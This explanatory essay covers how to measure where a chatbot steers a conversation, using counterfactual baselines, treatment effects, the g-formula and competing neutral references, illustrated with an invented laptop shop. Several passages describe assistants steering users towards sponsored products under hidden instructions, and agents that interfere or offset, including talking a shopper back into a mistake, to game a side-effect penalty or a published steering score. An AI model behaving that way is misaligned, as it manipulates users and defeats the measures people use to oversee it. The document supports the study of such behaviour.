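# Counterfactual baselines for measuring where a conversation was steered

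## What it means to measure steering in a conversation

A chatbot's replies help determine whether a conversation ends in a purchase, a vote, a change of mind or nothing much. Steering is a shift in the course or outcome of the conversation towards some target, relative to a stated baseline. The baseline is the alternative against which an observer compares the actual conversation, such as a different assistant, instruction or objective. Steering need not be intentional. The shift can be the same size whether a seller wrote an instruction to favour one product or the model leans towards that product without anyone having chosen it.

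The technical literature also uses "steering" to mean activation steering, which is editing a model's internal states while it generates text. At every layer, a language model holds its working state as a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. In the simplest version, which *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) takes as its basic setting, an engineer replaces h with h + αv, where v is a list of numbers associated with some behaviour and α sets the strength of the edit. Activation steering is a technique for changing a model, whereas conversational steering is an effect on a conversation, whatever produced it. A single study can involve both. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) measured how far six models' own positions tilt the advice they give. They then edited the hidden states of the three models whose internals they could access, and reversed the advice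 in two of them.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A reply depends on the trained model, standing instructions, the conversation so far and chance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages with roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the business that built the application, and user messages from the person typing, while assistant messages are "sampled from the language model". Researchers often call the standing instructions the system prompt, whoever wrote them. Users typically see only their own messages and the replies, and may not know that any instructions exist. They would not see a shop's instruction to favour a product, for example.

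To sample text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw a token other than the most probable one. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but a commercial service may still give different answers to the same request (*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, 2026).

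Two terms make this easier to handle, and Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, define both. The history is everything the two sides have written before a given point. The policy is the rule by which a speaker produces the next message from that history; for a chatbot it takes in the model, its training, its instructions and settings such as temperature. In their notation

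A_t ~ π_t( · | H_t ),

which reads: the assistant's message at turn t is a random draw from the distribution that policy π assigns to possible messages, given history H at that turn. A new system prompt makes a new policy even if the model underneath stays the same.

The user's messages enter the history too, so the user and the system produce the conversation jointly. Fresh and Shin imagine a therapist and an internet troll who each talk to a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. The chatbot's policy and opening message are the same in both conversations, but the therapist soon calms the exchange down, while the troll replies with an insult and starts a fight.

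### Why one transcript is not enough

Every reply affects where a conversation goes. An assistant that recommends a laptop moves the shopper towards it, and one that declines to choose also has an effect. Steering therefore has to mean more than having an effect, or every conversation would count as steered.

Chance also makes steering harder to measure. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to several AI products three times each. For each pair of answers to the same question, they divided the number of products that appeared in both by the number of distinct products in either. The average was 0.178 for ChatGPT's web interface, 0.287 for Gemini's, and 0.421 for the AI Overviews in Google Search. These figures underestimate the overlap because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different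 products. Still, ChatGPT's answers differed from one another about as much as they differed from Google's overviews. Someone who compared one ChatGPT answer with one overview and found different phones could not tell whether the difference came from the systems or from ordinary variation within one of them.

Rates over many replies can be much steadier than individual replies. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model recommended a political party to each of 6,022 survey respondents twice. About 900 of them (15%) got a different recommendation the second time, but the overall split between parties was practically identical. A policy fixes a distribution of replies, and a claim of steering is a claim about that distribution.

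A steady rate still needs a baseline before it can measure steering. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave models a system prompt for a flight-booking site with sponsoring airlines, and a choice between a sponsored flight and another at about half the price. Across 100 runs per model, ten open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with individual models between 17% and 81%. The sponsorship cue was present in these runs, so we need the rate without it to tell how much of the 46.9% the cue produced. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rate fell to 1.0%. This compares two user messages with the cue present both times, so it measures the effect of asking for a table.

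### Counterfactuals and treatment effects

The missing half is a counterfactual, which is what would have happened under the alternative. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, introduces the idea with a vaccine. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the vaccine and Y(0) without, and the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both, which is called the fundamental problem of causal inference. But researchers can estimate the average treatment effect by assigning the vaccine at random, so that the two groups resemble each other in everything else, and taking the difference between their average outcomes.

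In this vocabulary, a "treatment" is whatever the comparison varies, such as a paragraph in a system prompt. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* defines an effect as the effect of one treatment level *versus* another, for the same individual at the same time. The phrase "the effect of the assistant" is therefore incomplete without a specified alternative to the assistant.

An invented case shows how this carries over to conversations. A shop runs an assistant that compares two laptops, A and B, and the seller has added an instruction that favours A. An auditor takes one shopper's request and generates 100 conversations without the instruction and 100 with it, keeping everything else the same. Without it, the assistant recommends A in 50 conversations and B in 50. With it, the assistant recommends A in 68 and B in 32. The auditor names the ends of the scale, A as positive and B as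 negative, and subtracts:

68 − 50 = +18 percentage points.

This quantity, the signed shift, is an average treatment effect. The treatment is the seller's instruction, the reference is the same assistant without that instruction, and the outcome is the recommendation.

Steering is easier to measure in chatbots than in people. An auditor can run the same model from the same history as often as the budget allows, with and without the instruction, while a person who has read a recommendation cannot unread it. But the auditor still cannot tell which of the 68 conversations that ended in A did so because of the instruction. The +18 is a net figure. The instruction may have turned exactly 18 conversations from B to A and changed no others, but turning 50 from B to A and 32 from A to B would give the same totals.

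### Size without direction

Another common way to compare two policies is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a distribution P and a reference Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over every possible outcome x. With P as the laptop assistant under the seller's instruction and Q as the assistant without it, there are two outcomes and so two terms:

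0.68 · ln(0.68/0.50) + 0.32 · ln(0.32/0.50) ≈ 0.209 − 0.143 = 0.066.

The result is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the instruction had backfired and the assistant had recommended A in only 32 conversations, the two terms would swap places and the sum would stay the same.

| Recommendations of A per 100 (reference: 50) | Signed shift towards A | Divergence from the reference |
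|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 68 | +18 points | 0.066 |
| 32 | −18 points | 0.066 |

An instruction that increases sales of A gets the same score as one that reduces them. The divergence does depend on which distribution is the reference, so exchanging P and Q changes the result of the first calculation to 0.069, but this asymmetry does not show which laptop gained.

Divergence is still useful, chiefly when nobody knows the target in advance, because it responds to any change. But it also responds to changes nobody cares about. For example, an instruction to write shorter sentences could produce a large divergence over the full text of replies while the split between A and B stayed at 50 to 50.

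### Two meanings of "where"

"Where was the conversation steered?" can mean toward which outcome or at which turn. The signed shift shows the outcome, such as laptop A, but not the turn, which is the message after which that outcome became more likely. Suppose A is the lighter machine, and early on the assistant asks whether the shopper travels much. The shopper says yes. Most of the 18 points may be in place from then on, several messages before the reply that names A, so a reader who looks only at the recommendation will attribute the shift to the wrong message. Finding a sudden change at one turn also doesn't show what outcome, if any, the policy was aiming at.

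The figures 50 and 68 measure what the assistant said. They don't measure how many shoppers bought A or came to think it the better machine. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured people's choices directly. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored, though most participants did not know this. When a chatbot was instructed to persuade, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% when a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 22.4% when an ordinary search page ranked them near the top. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the instruction to persuade raised the share choosing sponsored books by 34.4 points. Replacing the search page with the persuading chatbot raised it by 38.8 points. Counting recommendations in transcripts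 could not have produced either figure, because people are free to ignore advice.

### Steering that is open, useful or requested

Steering can be disclosed, useful or requested, so a large shift is not proof of wrongdoing. When Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one. They also note that a conversational agent might help people put vague preferences into words and find products that suit them better, which would also register as a shift. Pradhan and colleagues found that all six of their models would argue either side of a contested question at nearly full strength on request, producing a very large shift that the user wanted. When giving advice, some models followed the user's leaning and others pushed their own, and Pradhan and colleagues declined to say which behaviour is better.

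Some studies are designed so that the platform's interests conflict with the user's. *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of AI shopping agents on simulated marketplaces, has the platform favour a random set of products that never includes the best one for the user. Any shift towards the favoured set is therefore bad for the user, and the benchmark's results apply to that case. In the laptop example, a shift towards A may not be bad for the shopper. If A is the better laptop for this shopper, the seller's instruction may have corrected the model's tendency to recommend a worse one, and the figure would still be +18.

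Rules about steering tend to depend on things the measured figure leaves out, such as intent and objectivity. OpenAI forbids its assistant to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", including by concealing relevant facts or through selective emphasis. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* also commits the company never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity. Comparing responses with and without a system message can show that the message changes recommendations. Other evidence is needed to establish why somebody wrote it, and people disagree about what an objective assistant would have recommended.

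### The order of work

The order of steps matters because replies have so many features that an auditor who runs the comparison before choosing the outcome will nearly always find a shift towards something.

1. State the effect. For the laptops, it is the change in the share of conversations that end with a recommendation of A, for this request.
2. Choose the reference, here the same assistant without the seller's instruction. A rival shop's assistant would answer a different question.
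3. Fix how to score direction. Two laptops make this easy; a reply that praises A and then recommends waiting for a sale needs a rule before anyone sees the results.
4. Run the comparison, with enough conversations on each side to estimate a rate.
5. Locate the turn at which the two sets of conversations part.
6. Test for error, which includes comparing the unmodified assistant with itself. Two batches of 100 conversations from one unchanged policy will seldom give exactly the same count.

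## Stating which effect is to be measured

The +18 points in the laptop example describe what an assistant recommended. To learn how the seller's instruction affected shoppers, an auditor has to include people who reply to the assistant, and "the effect of the conversation" can then mean several things. Fresh and Shin distinguish these meanings for experiments in which people talk to a chatbot about politics and then answer a survey, but their definitions fit any conversation with an outcome at the end.

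Besides the history H and the policy π, the notation includes Z, the condition to which a researcher assigns a person, such as "assistant with the seller's instruction". A_t is the assistant's message at turn t, C is the complete conversation, and Y is the outcome afterwards, such as 1 if the shopper buys laptop A and 0 if not. U is whatever the person brought to the conversation, such as preferences, temper and a fondness for arguing, much of which nobody records. As in the vaccine example, Y(z) is the outcome a person would have under condition z, and E is an average over people.

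| Effect of | Formula | Question for the laptop shop |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | E[Y(z) − Y(z′)] | Do more shoppers buy A if the shop puts them in one condition and not the other? |
| Opening message | E[Y(a₀) − Y(a₀′)] | Does the greeting matter? |
| Policy | E[Y(π) − Y(π′)] | What happens if the shop runs this assistant in place of that one? |
| One message at a fixed history | E[Y(h, a_t) − Y(h, a_t′)] | After exactly this exchange, does praising A now change what shoppers buy? |
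| Whole conversation | E[Y(c) − Y(c′)] | Would shoppers have bought differently after that conversation instead of this one? |
| Feature, such as civility | E[Y(d) − Y(d′)] | Does a more civil conversation sell more of A? |

The assignment effect is the effect of everything that differs between the two conditions. If the shop changes both the greeting and the seller's instruction, the comparison measures their combined effect and cannot separate one from the other. When only the instruction differs, the assignment effect and the policy effect are the same.

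The effect of one message must be defined relative to the conversation history before it, because the same words can have different effects after different histories. In one of Fresh and Shin's examples, a chatbot expresses understanding of a person's concern about democratic institutions. This sounds sincere after a long, respectful exchange but patronising after a string of dismissive replies.

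### What randomising the chatbot establishes

Random assignment lets a researcher estimate the effect of assignment in the same way as the effect of the vaccine. The other requirements are mild. Each condition must be well defined and have some people in it, and one person's assignment must not affect another's outcome. Fresh and Shin add that a policy must stay the same throughout the study. A chatbot that learns from its first hundred users which arguments work would not meet this requirement, because it would follow a different policy with the next hundred.

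Randomisation doesn't extend to the conversation that follows, because the user helps to write it. The therapist and the troll both talked to a bot instructed to be uncivil. Both belong in the average for the uncivil condition if the question is what happens when somebody deploys that bot. But if the researcher wants the effect of incivility itself and sorts the transcripts by how uncivil they turned out, the therapist's conversation is classed as civil and the troll's as uncivil. Any difference in their attitudes to democracy may have existed before the conversations began.

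Using the random assignment as an instrument partly solves this problem, because it provides variation in incivility that doesn't depend on the user's character. But this recovers the effect of incivility only for people whose conversations the uncivil bot made more uncivil, so it describes trolls and leaves out therapists. It also assumes that the assignment affects the outcome only through incivility, though an uncivil bot may also make conversations shorter or more emotional. Finally, it assumes that the assignment never makes anyone's conversation more civil, but some people respond to rudeness by becoming more polite.

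### Confounding by the user's lean

Many auditors have chat logs but no experiment. Suppose a log covers 200 shoppers, of whom 100 leaned towards A before they started and 100 towards B. Based on what they write, the assistant praises A to 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. Suppose also that the praise has no effect, so shoppers who lean towards A buy A 80% of the time and those who lean towards B buy A 20% of the time, whether or not they hear it praised.

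| | Heard praise of A | Did not hear it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaned towards A | 64 of 80 bought A | 16 of 20 bought A |
| Leaned towards B | 4 of 20 bought A | 16 of 80 bought A |
| All shoppers | 68 of 100 | 32 of 100 |

The 36-point difference in the bottom row comes from the lean, not from the praise. The lean is a confounder because it influences both the message and the outcome. Among people with the same lean, the rate is the same with or without praise: 80% for those who leaned towards A and 20% for the others. Weighting the two groups equally gives 50% with or without praise, so the effect is zero.

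This adjustment requires a record of the lean, but a log shows it only through what shoppers typed. Fresh and Shin call the necessary condition sequential ignorability. It requires that, among conversations with the same history, the choice of next message be as good as random. They doubt that this holds in practice, since a history may not capture a person's changing beliefs or engagement. That worry seems right for a human salesperson, who can see the customer's face, but it is weaker for a chatbot. If the log contains every input the model received, the shopper's mood can affect the next message only through those inputs, and any remaining variation comes from random sampling. The condition then holds by construction. It can fail when the model also uses something the log omits, such as a stored memory of earlier chats.

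The bigger obstacle with a chatbot is that almost every history is unique after a few messages, so the log rarely contains a second shopper with the same history and a different next message. Analysts can group histories by a summary, such as topic or tone, but whatever the summary leaves out still biases the comparison. A researcher who controls the assistant can instead randomise the message at a chosen turn, and the result applies to the histories where the message was randomised.

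### When each reply is both a result and a cause

Over several turns, the lean is also no longer fixed. A shopper's reply partly reflects what the assistant said first, and it influences what the assistant says next. An analyst who ignores the reply leaves the confounding in. Holding the reply constant causes two new problems, which *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes for medical studies. It blocks the part of the first message's effect that works by changing the reply. It can also introduce collider bias, a false association that appears when an analyst holds constant something with two causes. For example, a shopper who gives a lukewarm reply about A after hearing it praised may be a different sort of person from one who gives the same reply after hearing nothing.

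The epidemiologist James Robins developed a remedy in the 1980s, the g-formula. For a first message A₁, a reply R, a second message A₂ and an outcome Y, it is

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = Σ_r E[Y | A₁ = a₁, R = r, A₂ = a₂] · P(R = r | A₁ = a₁).

The formula takes the average outcome for each kind of reply under the two chosen messages and weights it by how common that reply is *after the first of them*. It gives the right answer under three assumptions.

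- Consistency: a person who actually received messages a₁ and a₂ has the outcome Y(a₁, a₂).
- Positivity: after every reply that occurs, each second message under comparison has some chance of following.
- Sequential exchangeability: the first message is as good as random, and so is the second among people with the same first message and the same reply.

Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, test the formula on an invented cohort of 15,000 patients. Because they made up every potential outcome, they know the true effects. Their numbers work just as well for shoppers. Say that at each of two turns the assistant may warn that laptop A has a weak battery, and that it gives the first warning at random. Without that warning 60% of shoppers reply that they like A, and with it only 20% do. The assistant then gives the second warning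 mostly to shoppers who like A. These are the shares who end up buying A:

| | Reply: likes A | Reply: does not |
|---|---|---|
| Warned twice | 80% | 40% |
| Never warned | 90% | 30% |

The g-formula gives 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.48 for two warnings and 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.66 for none. Two warnings therefore lower purchases of A by 18 percentage points, which is the true effect in the cohort. Two methods that are more obvious than the g-formula give incorrect estimates.

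| Method | Warned twice | Never warned | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the raw rates | 51% | 39% | +12 points |
| Adjust for the reply, using its overall frequency | 59% | 59% | about 0 |
| g-formula | 48% | 66% | −18 points |

In the raw comparison, the warnings appear to increase purchases of A, because the assistant gave the second one mainly to people who already liked A. The ordinary adjustment applies the whole cohort's share of shoppers who like A, 48%, to both groups. It therefore leaves out the first warning's main effect, which was to cut that share from 60% to 20%. The cohort also contains the collider problem. Among shoppers whose reply shows no liking for A, those who heard the first warning would have bought A 60% of the time if they had received no warnings at all, compared with 30% for those who did not hear it.

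For longer conversations, the g-formula needs one more factor for each user reply. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* gives the formula for three treatments and notes that the models become harder to fit when each step involves several variables. A typed reply is much harder to model than several variables. Each factor is in effect a model of how people answer, so a g-formula for free conversation needs something close to a simulated user. Replaying a conversation with the recorded user messages fixed leaves these factors out, so the shopper still answers a warning that the assistant no longer gives.

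### Evidence from crisis counselling

In *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) avoided modelling replies by asking a coarser question. They asked how the outcome would change if a crisis counselling service gave a conversation to one counsellor instead of another with different habits, such as using more positive language. This is closer to a policy effect than to the effect of any single message. Their data came from Crisis Text Line, where volunteers counsel people in distress by text message, and covered about 1.18 million conversations taken by the 4,861 counsellors who had each taken at least 80.

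The researchers had to deal with two biases. The first is that counsellors on different shifts meet different people, so a good record may reflect easier conversations. Within a shift, the service assigns conversations at random or nearly so (it puts clear cases of suicidal thinking first), so the researchers compared counsellors on the same shift. The second is that a conversation going well can change what the counsellor writes. For example, counsellors write "you're welcome" after somebody thanks them, so the phrase is correlated with success but doesn't cause it. The researchers therefore measured each counsellor's habits in one half of their conversations and their outcomes in the other half.

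Several apparent effects then shrank or disappeared. Conversations that came to a proper close averaged 28.4 messages, against 20.0 for those the texter abandoned, but abandoned conversations are shorter nearly by definition. After both corrections, a counsellor's tendency towards long conversations had no significant effect on closure. Positive language also mostly reflected circumstances, perhaps because counsellors used more of it with people who were easier to help. Counsellors who wrote longer messages, or whose wording stayed closer to the texter's, still received better ratings.

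The remaining effects were modest. Using counsellors' past habits, a model could predict which of two counsellors on a shift would get better ratings 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For closure, its accuracy was 50.8%. Only 29% of conversations received a rating. Zhang and colleagues also caution against telling counsellors to write more, since long messages may only be a sign of eloquence. The study estimates the effect of choosing counsellors who write at length, which is a different intervention from making counsellors write at length.

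### Isolating one feature of a text

Changing only one feature of a text is hard because features tend to occur together. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which 1,886 voters rated politicians' biographies. Biographies that mention military service may also differ in education, family and length, so we can't simply attribute a higher rating to the service. Asking a language model to write the biographies doesn't solve this, because the model has learned the same associations and may change the other details too.

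In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) search for the feature of a text that has the largest effect, rather than comparing one exact text with another. Hardly any text occurs twice, so the data can't support a comparison of exact texts, and knowing the best paragraph for one course catalogue entry would not help anyone write the next. Searching for a feature could suit an auditor who doesn't know what in the replies mattered. The auditor should then measure that feature's effect on fresh conversations, because a search for the largest effect tends to pick features whose effects look large by chance.

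For a feature chosen in advance, the natural target is its effect when everything else in the text stays the same. Ben-Michael and Branson (2026), in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, explain why no experiment can estimate this. Whether a message praises A depends entirely on its words, so the same message without the praise is a different message. They instead compare texts that match on a numerical summary of their other features. No texts would match on a summary that captured everything, but texts that match on a crude one can still differ in other ways. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) provides a measure of each risk, overlap for the first and fidelity for the second.

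Ben-Michael and Branson address the problem before the experiment starts by generating many candidate texts and choosing how often to use each, so that texts with the feature otherwise resemble those without it. The chosen texts may no longer be typical of what people ordinarily read. Imai and Nakamura instead adjust for the other features after the experiment. They train a second network to summarize the other features that affect ratings, using the hidden states of the model that generated or reproduced each text. With this adjustment, military experience still had a significant effect on voters' ratings. The method works only with a model whose hidden states the researcher can read, which rules out most commercial assistants.

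The feature must also be able to change while the rest of the text stays the same, a condition called separability. *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) uses a sentence about America's legal commitment to Hong Kong, which a writer can add to an argument or leave out. The ideological slant of a passage would not qualify, because changing it means changing the framing and content too. Similarly, in a reply about laptops, "mentions that A is lighter" is a usable feature, but "favours A" is doubtful unless the auditor counts all the changes that come with it as part of the treatment.

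Nakamura and Imai also take order into account. They reanalysed an experiment with about 4,000 survey respondents and found that the effect of the commitment argument depended on where it appeared in the text. Early sentences can nearly determine what comes later, so few texts are available for some comparisons. They therefore estimate the effect of making the feature somewhat more or less likely at each position, by multiplying its odds by a chosen number. For instance, doubling the odds raises a probability of 20% to 33%. However, their respondents read the whole text before answering, so their replies could not influence later sentences.

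*C3T* (Rafiuddin and Sen, 2026) uses real social-media threads about rumours. Its model estimates that corrections and evidence make later replies less negative and that personal attacks make them more negative. These estimates assume that, given the recorded thread, who posts a correction is as good as random. If people tend to post corrections in calm threads and avoid angry ones, corrections will appear to calm threads down, except to the extent that the recorded text shows how angry the thread already was. Training also penalises the model if switching off a type of message that a post contains barely changes its predictions, which pushes the model towards finding some effect.

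## Choosing what counts as neutral

The auditor compared the laptop assistant with and without the seller's instruction and found a shift of +18 points towards A. Someone who suspects the shop of favouring A may have a different comparison in mind. Suppose the 100 requests now come from 100 different shoppers, and the assistant still recommends A to 68 of them with the instruction and to 50 without it. An older model, which the shop used last year with no such instruction, recommends A to 60. The auditor also applies the advice in an independent buying guide to each request, and it favours A for 75 of the shoppers. Before the conversation, 40 of the shoppers said they would choose A.

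| Reference | Share for A | Shift of the observed 68% |
|---|---|---|
| Same assistant without the instruction | 50% | +18 points |
| Last year's model | 60% | +8 points |
| Independent buying guide | 75% | −7 points |
| Shoppers' own choice beforehand | 40% | +28 points |

All four figures are correct, although one is negative. The +18 is the effect of the instruction. The +8 is the effect of replacing last year's assistant with this one, whose new model recommends A 10 points less often and whose instruction adds 18 points. The −7 compares the assistant with a standard of good advice, and the +28 compares it with what the shoppers wanted when they arrived.

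The seller's instruction raises the rate from 50% to 68%, an increase of 18 points whatever the reference. But the distance from the reference can grow or shrink. It grows from 10 points to 28 if the reference is the shoppers' own choice (40%), and shrinks from 25 to 7 if it is the buying guide (75%). An auditor who regards the guide as neutral would conclude that the instruction made the assistant less biased.

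Anything already present in the reference cannot show up in the shift. Choosing a reference therefore means deciding which influences to treat as innocent.

### Doing nothing

Silence is hard to define in a conversation, even though a silent assistant seems unable to steer anyone. The shop might never have installed the assistant, in which case shoppers would use the search page or ask a friend. The assistant might send an empty message, which most people would take for a fault. Or it might decline to choose, which is still a reply. These alternatives can give different results. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the persuading chatbot's effect was larger when compared with a search page than with a neutral chatbot.

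Using inaction as the baseline also means treating any influence the shopper would face without the assistant as neutral. If A has the larger advertising budget, shoppers on their own may mostly buy A, and an assistant that merely mentioned B would count as steering them.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied a related problem, which is how to stop a software agent from causing needless damage while it does a task. The agent receives a reward minus a penalty:

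r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, d measures how far the resulting state is from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers tried several baselines in small simulated worlds and found that some reward bad behaviour.

With a *starting-state* baseline, s′ is the world as the agent found it. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid a penalty. The researchers call this interference. In a conversation, the starting state is what the shopper believed on arrival. If an assistant lost points whenever that belief changed, it would have a reason to keep shoppers away from reviews. An auditor who uses this baseline also blames the assistant for changes of mind that would have happened anyway,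 such as when the shopper notices the price.

An *inaction* baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer now eats the sushi in both versions, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The agent removes the vase and collects the reward. Because the vase is broken in the baseline, an intact one counts as a deviation, so the agent puts it back on the belt to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Something similar could happen with a shopper who is about to buy a laptop that can't run her software and asks the assistant to check. Once the assistant has warned her, her better choice deviates from the baseline, and the assistant could reduce the penalty by talking her back into the mistake.

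The *stepwise inaction* baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its last action. Each change counts once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. In its simplest form, however, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline includes the breakage too. The assistant's early question about travel also has a delayed effect, because it recommends nothing itself, and each later comparison starts from a history that already contains the shopper's yes.

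The proposed remedy is to continue from both states with the agent inactive and compare what happens later. For the laptop shop, it makes more sense to have the unmodified assistant continue both conversations, because if the assistant stops replying, there is no further conversation to measure.

An agent learns to interfere or offset only if someone trains it to reduce the penalty, and an auditor who only measures steering doesn't do that. But a company that publishes a steering score will probably train its models to improve that score, so a baseline that rewards bad behaviour is risky even if it is first used only for measurement.

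### Leaving things as they are

Another option is to compare a system with whatever is already in place. This suits a company deciding whether to release an update, and the data are usually easy to get. But it treats any existing lean as neutral. If a shop makes its assistant favour A by 3 more points in each of six releases, and always compares a release with the one before, each comparison shows only +3 although the total is +18. Comparing every release with the same early version would reveal the drift, but not any lean already present in that version.

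Describing the status quo can also influence people. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks what share of the budget should go to schools. If a model replies with only the current share, 30%, the user may take that fact as an endorsement of the figure.

### Balanced replies and expert replies

A balanced reply gives A and B the same space and tone, which is a reasonable neutral baseline if the laptops are about equally good or the choice depends on taste. But if the guide is right that A suits 75 of the 100 shoppers and B suits the rest, an assistant that recommends each laptop 50 times recommends the wrong one to at least 25 people. Recommending at random has the same fault, and it also ignores what the shopper asked for. Fisher and colleagues describe a political version of this problem, in which presenting opposing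 views as equals can mislead people about how credible each one is, and aiming for neutrality may require a model to include misinformation.

Balance also depends on which options the reply includes. A reply that is fair between laptops A and B may leave out a third laptop, or repairing the old one.

Using an expert's reply as the baseline means giving options space according to their merit, not equal space. This works well for questions with a factual answer, such as which battery lasts longer. But it treats the expert's judgement, tastes and incentives as neutral, so a buying guide that earns commission on sales may need its own audit. An expert also can't tell shoppers how much they should care about weight compared with screen size. In political disputes about values, the choice of expert can determine which answer is treated as neutral.

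### The user's own view

The auditor can use the shopper's earlier choice as the reference, which avoids relying on anyone else's idea of a good laptop. But this treats agreement as neutral, so an assistant that simply repeated everyone's first choice would show no shift, while one that told a shopper about a real defect would show a large one. Many shoppers also have no first choice, or make one up when asked. Fisher and colleagues discuss a political version of this idea, in which each user gets a system that shares their leaning. They also cite research showing that people preferred models that reinforced their views, so users may well like such a system.

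A more demanding reference is the choice the shopper would endorse on reflection, with time to think and all the relevant facts, including the fact that the seller wrote an instruction. This standard seems closest to what people mean when they object to manipulation. Under this standard, persuasion is legitimate if the person would still accept the result after learning how it came about. Nobody can observe this choice, but an auditor could approximate it by telling shoppers about the instruction, showing them the buying guide and asking them again a week later. Asking right after the conversation is less reliable, because a persuasive assistant may have changed what shoppers think matters in a laptop. Even after a week, their answers may depend on which facts they saw and in what order.

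### Harm relative to a default

People usually want to know about steering because they suspect that it harms someone, but harm also needs a baseline. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of an action a as the expected value of

max{0, U(ā) − U(a)},

where U is how well off the person ends up and ā is a default action. Benefit is the same expression with the two terms swapped, and benefit minus harm gives the average effect of choosing a over the default.

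They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. A second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both raise survival from 50% to 80%, but only the second harms anyone. Half of the patients it kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. Its expected benefit is 0.4, so its net effect is 0.3, the same as the first treatment's.

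A signed shift hides harm in the same way because it is a net figure. Even if the +18 means shoppers did better on average, some may have ended up with a worse laptop. Finding out how many did requires a causal model, because rates alone do not show what each person would have bought under the default.

Richens and colleagues let the user of their formula choose the default. For a new medicine it may be a placebo, and for a negligent doctor it may be standard clinical practice. Suppose a shopper would be better off with B, but an assistant following an instruction persuades her to buy A. The instruction harmed her if the default is the unmodified assistant and it would have sold her B, but she suffered no harm if the default is last year's model and it would also have sold her A.

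*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead uses a default *utility*, a level of wellbeing. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level. This helps when another cause would have produced the same result. In one of the paper's examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack. All the refugees would have died without the bombing too, so comparing the bombing with no bombing shows no difference in deaths, but it seems clear that the drone harmed them. The paper's definition of causation can hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody, and the bombing then counts as the cause of their deaths.

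A conversation can contain a similar backup. Suppose the assistant's praise persuades a shopper to buy A, but a banner at the checkout would have persuaded her if the praise had not. She would still buy A without the praise, so the measured shift is zero even though the praise persuaded her. An auditor who suspects a backup can remove the banner from both sides of the comparison.

Beckers and colleagues accept that people will disagree about the default and regard this as a feature of their definition. They describe a patient who dies because an automated system missed a tumour. The family points out that a human would probably have found it. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate overall and that the right comparison is with outcomes under the best policy. The two sides can agree on every fact about the scan and still disagree about the default. Arguing about the default directly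 seems more useful than arguing over a disputed statistic.

### Political neutrality

People have argued about neutral replies most in politics. Fisher and colleagues define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. The ideal itself favours values such as tolerance and civility. Moderate views are also a political position, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Taking no position helps whichever side is stronger. They add that people select the training data, and that a model can be neutral on average but still give one-sided replies because it samples them at random.

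The lack of a neutral midpoint is a more serious problem for measuring steering than random variation between replies. Collecting more replies helps with random variation, but it doesn't establish where zero should be.

Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. They rate each one for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and how much control it leaves the user.

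| Approximation | What it involves | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | A related reply that does not answer the question | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | All reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | A biased answer with a label that describes the bias | Safety, fairness |
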